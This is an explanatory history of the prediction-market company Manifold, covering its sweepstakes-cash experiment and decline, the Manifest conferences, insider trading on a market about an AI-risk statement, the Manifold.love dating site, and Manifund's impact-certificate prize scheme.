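Stephen Grugett drew a different conclusion from the same weak results. In *Why pivot*, he told users bluntly that Manifold was not working as a business and that real money could save it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024), Alexander also described the company's growth and revenue as not too impressive. He thought its flat user numbers were the strongest argument against his hope that forecasting would gradually become mainstream.

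The plan relied on American sweepstakes law. A customer buys points and receives sweepstakes tokens as a bonus, then bets the tokens and exchanges any winnings for cash. Because the company does not sell the tokens directly, it can offer something close to gambling without a gambling licence.

Mana then became a possible debt for the company. In a reply to Henri's *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week*, Chen estimated that the company had issued about $1.2 million of mana and had $1.5 million in the bank. Paying out all the mana at 100 to the dollar would have left $300,000. The company decided to move to 1,000 to the dollar, which would reduce the cost to $120,000 and leave $1.38 million. Chen called the change "a terrible solution". Grugett denied that it was a devaluation, since users could first donate their holdings in full and would then be able to win cash, but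 he conceded that it was "absolutely bad vibes".

Manifold introduced its token, sweepcash, in September 2024, according to the encyclopedia entry *Manifold (prediction market)*. It added a cash version of selected questions alongside the play-money one. Manifold excluded users outside the United States from the cash markets and required everyone else to give a legal name, date of birth, phone number and address, according to its *Sweepstakes FAQ*. For these markets, the company gave up the instant sign-up that it had credited for its success with LK-99.

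The presidential election that November brought more business to the whole industry. Manifold told investors in January 2025 that monthly mana sales had risen from $10,000 to $150,000, which was more than it had sold in all of 2023. It wanted to raise $5 million and build a "sportsbook for everything", although it had previously avoided sports. The surge faded for its larger competitors too. Fortune (2025) found that American downloads of Kalshi's app had passed 100,000 a day in October 2024 and fallen by well over 90% by the following June.

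Sweepcash ended on 28 March 2025, after barely six months. Manifold told investors that few people had used it, that it had made the site confusing, and that users associated the brand with play money. The expected loosening of federal rules also favoured Kalshi, which was better placed to offer election and sports markets directly. The company, now three people, stopped pursuing the mass market. It planned to seek users in technology and finance, focus on AI forecasting, and earn money from employers through a job board and sponsored tournaments.

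Usage had fallen by then. Only 886 people traded on the site on 14 March 2025, a record low. That figure excludes people who visited without trading, so it is not directly comparable with the 2,000 DAU of a year earlier. The creator of Manifold's *CoolFold 25 Challenge*, a user's market on assorted statistics, settled its question on average MAU for 2025 at about 8,000. This number is uncertain because a commenter had pointed out that the site's statistics page no longer listed MAU. Traders in another market put the chance of Manifold becoming "super and hyper popular" by the end of 2026 at 14%, with benchmarks of 100,000 MAU or 10,000 DAU.

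In autumn 2025, Stephen Grugett and Ian Phillips founded MNX, a separate company that runs a cryptocurrency exchange for real-money bets on the AI industry. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* of March 2026, Grugett told Alexander that the new company was for hedging, or using bets as insurance against losses elsewhere. The founders believed that Polymarket and Kalshi already served gamblers and that Metaculus served people who wanted forecasts. Digital Today reported that MNX had raised $6.4 million, more than Grugett had sought for Manifold a year earlier.

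## Manifest and the wider community

Manifold held its first conference, Manifest, in Berkeley, California, from 22 to 24 September 2023. The company said on the event's website, *Manifest* (2023), that it wanted to give the forecasting community a physical place to gather. The advertised guests included the economist Robin Hanson, the statistician Nate Silver, and the heads of Kalshi and Polymarket. The organisers later reported 250 attendees on the next year's site, *Manifest* (2024).

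Chen had the idea for the festival on 6 May, at a meetup in Lighthaven, a converted hotel with many corners for small groups to talk. According to his notes, Manifold's *The recipe for a festival with a median score of 10/10*, he recruited Saul Munn, a first-year college student, after two video calls. The pair planned the event in their spare time until a month beforehand, when it became too much work for two people and David Chee and others joined. Chen spent about 70% of his preparation time persuading people to come. The score in the title means that at least half of those who rated the event gave it full marks, though people who enjoy a festival are more likely to answer its survey.

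*Announcing Manifest 2023* (Manifest, Munn and Austin, 2023) describes a programme of interviews, panels, an estimation contest, poker, and a murder mystery with betting. Students and employees of forecasting organisations got in free. *Last chance get tickets to Manifest 2023* (2023) lists Kalshi and Polymarket as sponsors. Both competed with Manifold for forecasters' attention. Polymarket's staff talked at the conference about eventually letting users create their own real-money markets, which would have copied the feature that most distinguished Manifold at its launch.

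### Talks on regulation, hiring and journalism

On the day of the conference, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the main American regulator of prediction markets, refused to let Kalshi offer markets on elections. According to Astral Codex Ten, Pratik Chougule, who lobbies for prediction markets, said the commission feared that it would have to judge disputed elections, because election fraud would also be fraud against everyone who had bet on the result. Alexander thought a market could avoid this if people bet on whom a named source would certify as the winner. Chougule expected no liberalisation soon, but thought the regulator was too busy to pursue small projects unless they misbehaved or grew very fast.

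Hanson discussed how prediction markets could become useful to more than a few hobbyists. He compared them to steam engines, which the ancient Greeks had but which caught on only when people adapted them to one job, pumping water out of coal mines. He tentatively suggested adapting prediction markets to hiring. A company would buy a ready-made product at the start of a hiring round, and its managers would predict which candidates would earn good evaluations or promotions after a set time. The seller would have to decide who should take part, how to train them, and what counted as success, and then improve the product with each customer.

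The company would never learn how rejected candidates would have performed, so it would have to cancel the bets on them and could check the forecasts only for people its managers already liked enough to hire. Manifold was an obvious place to try the idea but, as Chen had complained, it did not use markets to hire its own staff.

Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox, told Alexander why reporters rarely cite prediction markets. Many have never heard of them, and those who have expect their editors to cut anything unfamiliar. The editors' caution is reasonable, since explaining a prediction market can distract from an article about something else. News organisations also prefer to quote other official-sounding institutions. Matthews had wanted to quote a forecaster from Samotsvety, which did so well in the 2023 contest, but expected to have to explain why a group with an odd Russian name deserved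 trust. A "fellow at the Forecasting Research Institute" would have been easier to cite. If Matthews was right, better forecasts alone would not have brought Manifold much more coverage.

### Press coverage and later conferences

Manifest brought Manifold one prominent article. Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* had mentioned the site's LK-99 market on *Hard Fork*, the podcast he hosts with Casey Newton, and one of the founders invited him to Berkeley. In his October article, excerpted in *NYT on the Manifest forecasting conference*, Roose compared the event to a cross between a Math Olympiad and Burning Man, and presented prediction markets as a remedy for punditry, in which people often lose nothing by being wrong.

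Roose began with a market on whether there would be an orgy at the conference. The price was 28% when he arrived and 47% on the second day. It was 100% on the third, because there had been one. The market was a joke, but it illustrates a limit of the system. Anyone holding YES shares could profit by organising the event, so the price partly reflected what bettors intended to do.

While Roose was interviewing one attendee for the article, the man used this inside information to place a large bet that the *New York Times* would cover Manifold in 2023. Roose told the story on the podcast, as transcribed in *Prediction markets covered in the NYT podcast Hard Fork*. He had come to think the movement deserved attention, but he worried about a society that gambled on everything. Newton was more sceptical. Cryptocurrency promoters had also argued that people behave better with something at stake,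 but Newton thought the money had made people behave worse. Whales vs. Minnows suggests that play money can have a similar effect.

Manifest had not raised daily active users, but Manifold told investors that it had been a "huge success" in interesting important people in prediction markets. The company considered such events a good bet because prestige matters in ways that are hard to quantify. This judgement is difficult to test, but the company may have underestimated the conference's effect on usage, since the article that Alexander credited with October's spike in users grew out of the invitation to Manifest.

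The conference became an annual event, always at Lighthaven. For the second, in June 2024, Manifold (2024) aimed for 500 to 700 people, at least twice the first year's attendance. The 2025 website invited visitors to bet on whether the notable guests would turn up (Manifest, 2025). For 12–14 June 2026, Manifest expected 500 to 650 people and described the festival as "ostensibly about prediction markets", with AI, economics, policy and writing also on the agenda. The format spread to a spin-off in Washington. In *Manifest x DC After Action Report*, its organisers explain that they fill a main stage in advance and let attendees run everything else, so that people can try odd ideas while the audience still has something to see.

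### The market on an AI risk statement

Insider betting had caused a more serious dispute that May. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, was preparing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Its signatories included the heads of leading AI companies. On 20 May, a Manifold user called Quinesweeper, who already knew about the plan, opened three markets on whether a prominent new statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July.

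Manifold later recounted the episode in its newsletter. The May market opened at 50%, but traders soon pushed it down to 10% because they had no reason to expect a statement within days. The user Firstuserhere then began buying YES. The market had so little liquidity that bets of about M300 ($3) caused visible spikes, which other traders reversed. Quinesweeper started buying the next day. Some users suspected a plan to resolve the market falsely, so Manifold promised to correct any false resolution, letting people bet on the question itself.

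CAIS privately asked Quinesweeper to delete the market. Quinesweeper sold the YES shares and, on 23 May, asked Manifold whether it would delete markets at an organisation's request. Chen replied that Manifold had no policy of deleting markets to protect confidential information. Quinesweeper then hid some comments, changed usernames and unlisted the market, which made people more curious. Meanwhile, a user called Hyperion had seen the statement, the signatories and the release date. Hyperion told two others, and all three bet heavily on YES.

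Even so, the price settled around 50%. Insiders filled the comments with memes, and some users decided people were buying YES as a joke. Several insiders also agreed not to buy above 55% so they could keep buying shares cheaply from people betting NO.

Under the market maker's pricing, this kind of patience gets an insider more shares for the same money. In the pool of 100 YES and 100 NO shares described earlier, a single M50 bet buys 83.3 YES shares. An insider who bets M25, waits for a sceptic to push the price back to 50%, and then bets another M25 gets 90 YES shares in total.

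Jack, then the site's top trader, was 95% sure that someone had inside information but thought the release date was still uncertain. On 29 May he put the chance of a statement by the end of the month at 55%. He bet NO in the May market and YES in the other two, and lost a sizable amount of mana overall.

The statement came out the next morning. Katja Grace, a writer on AI who had signed it, had heard a rumour about when it would appear and kept refreshing the page until it was up. At 10:06 she bought enough YES to raise the price from 59% to 92%. CAIS announced the statement on Twitter at 10:30.

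Manifold's leaders generally welcomed insider trading. In an interview for TIME's *Looking for Love?*, Stephen Grugett argued that it makes markets more efficient. This case only partly supports him. A price near 50% gave outsiders much better warning than one of 10%. But the insiders who knew the date could have moved the price close to 100% a week earlier, and they earned more by hiding what they knew.

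Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, raised a different objection, that an early leak could have reached the press before CAIS had a press release ready, and that rushing the statement out would have weakened it. He accepted that the market helped people judge whether a statement was coming, but thought it risked leaving the public worse informed overall.

Manifold apologised to CAIS for any stress, but said that CAIS had never contacted it directly and that deleting a market would be unprecedented and would itself attract attention. It suggested that such a market could sometimes help, by prompting someone to write a missing statement or by building anticipation. It conceded that the first benefit did not apply here, because an insider had opened the market, and that the second was weak for such a small site. Manifold expected to keep refusing deletions, and recommended its recently released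 private groups to organisations that wanted to contain the risk.

Hendrycks had the better argument about this market's value, since a few days' notice of a statement helped hardly anyone make a decision. But by 23 May, deleting the market would probably have confirmed the rumour. One reader of Manifold's account argued that the company should never remove a market for reasons connected to its subject, because careful observers would learn from the removal. The reader put more of the responsibility on insiders who had agreed to keep the secret and on CAIS's own precautions. Google had already indexed the statement by mistake.

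### Manifold.love

Manifold's users also knew a lot about each other. In the summer of 2023, the team noticed that markets on dating and relationships consistently drew attention, and in October it launched a dating site called Manifold.love. Anyone could propose a match between two users and bet on whether they would have a relationship lasting at least six months. The pair were supposed to take a high price as a sign that they should meet.

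Writing soon after the launch, Alexander found the site easier to use than most dating sites but saw several problems with the betting. It wasn't clear whether a market could ever resolve NO for two people who never met. Users also couldn't tell whether a bet came from a perceptive friend or from a member of the proposed couple. Finally, most pairs have a tiny chance of lasting six months, and it is much cheaper to raise a very low price than to lower it.

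Under the constant-product rule, this difference can be large. In a pool that would hold 100 shares of each kind at 50%, raising the price from 2% to 3% costs about M3.3, while bringing it back down costs about M131. The person who corrects the price makes only M3.3 if the couple fails, and has to wait for the market to resolve, so a hopeful suitor can outbid a much better-informed sceptic.

Alexander estimated that M400 ($4) would be enough to make him a famous user's top match, at 20%, ahead of about 30 other suggestions. He said this might be a reasonable way to get someone's attention, but it would not be a forecast. One user later told TIME that creating a market was like using Facebook's old "poke" button, with friends joining in to encourage the match. Nathan Young, a forecasting consultant, took the prices more seriously and messaged someone traders had picked for him. He knew many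 people on the site and thought friends like him could supply useful information.

The company then replaced the bets with compatibility questions. In remarks collected in *Manifold Love*, Alexander was sad to see the bets go but could not say they had worked well. Betting returned on 10 February 2024. A user who paid $100 got a market on whom they would go on a third date with, and the site put the money into that market as mana. This gave matchmakers a reason to look for good candidates, and a third date would settle a bet much sooner than a six-month relationship. Users without a third date within six months got their money back.

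Manifold.love had 1,747 users that month, almost all from the rationalist and effective altruist communities and similar circles. James Grugett told TIME that it would "take over the world", but admitted that the team had not found a model that would achieve this. Young gave it a 2–5% chance of becoming a stable dating app for a larger community. By mid-March the company had stopped investing in it, and one Manifund evaluator noted that it was in maintenance mode. A user organised two Manifold.love dating shows in London with live betting. According to a comment on Manifund's *London Manifold.love dating shows*, someone met a partner there and they were still together two years later.

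### Manifund and the community fund

Users did a great deal for Manifold without being employees. In his farewell note, Chen, writing as akrolsmir, thanked them for building tools and hosting meetups and the dating shows. Manifund, the charity that grew out of the company, offered some ways to reward them with real money.

Most of Manifund's work had little to do with the site. In its review of 2023, Manifund reported sending $2.06 million to 88 projects, about three quarters of it for technical AI safety. Forecasting received only $76,000 across 35 projects. Manifund also ran the programme that let users give mana to charity as dollars, by then limited to $10,000 a month. Users valued it, and many complained when the payment company Stripe asked Manifold to stop. Manifund rated the programme four out of ten and was not trying to improve it.

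Manifold (2023) offered $30,000 in prizes for users' own projects, awarded monthly from 15 December 2023 to 15 February 2024. The scheme used impact certificates, which work like shares in a charitable project. Users could propose a project and sell investors a share of any future prize to fund the work. An investor who bought a fifth of a project that later won $1,000 would receive $200. Manifold judged how much each project had been worth to the company and paid only for finished work.

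Evaluators gave separate dollar values, and the median set the result. The final valuations that Manifund published show how much they could disagree.

| Project | Lowest valuation | Highest valuation | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration City, a site comparing platforms' accuracy, and other projects | $3,000 | $8,000 | $3,500 |
| Case's improvements to Manifold's code | $2,750 | $8,000 | $3,000 |
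| Mirrorbot, a tool for sourcing good markets | $2,500 | $3,000 | $2,500 |
| London dating shows | $1,000 | $3,600 | $1,750 |
| A tool for betting on college admissions | $100 | $3,200 | $1,500 |
| SirCryptomind's moderation | $400 | $1,000 | $400 |

These were modest sums for the work. Mirrorbot's creator had originally agreed to build it for M20,000, or $200. SirCryptomind had resolved many hundreds of neglected markets around the new year, but one evaluator thought a larger award would be unfair to other moderators. Bransfield's proposal for curated dashboards was worth nothing in January because he had not started it.

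The fund paid out $16,000 to 12 projects, just over half of what Manifold had offered. Manifund (2024) found that the certificates added complications and few benefits. Creators turned down every monthly offer before the last, because each covered only the work done so far and they expected the value to rise. An automated market maker made the certificates easier to trade but left them overpriced, since nobody could bet against a project without already owning part of it. Staff grew tired of the evaluations, and the last round was a month late. The best projects had raised no money from investors in advance, so Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked as well.
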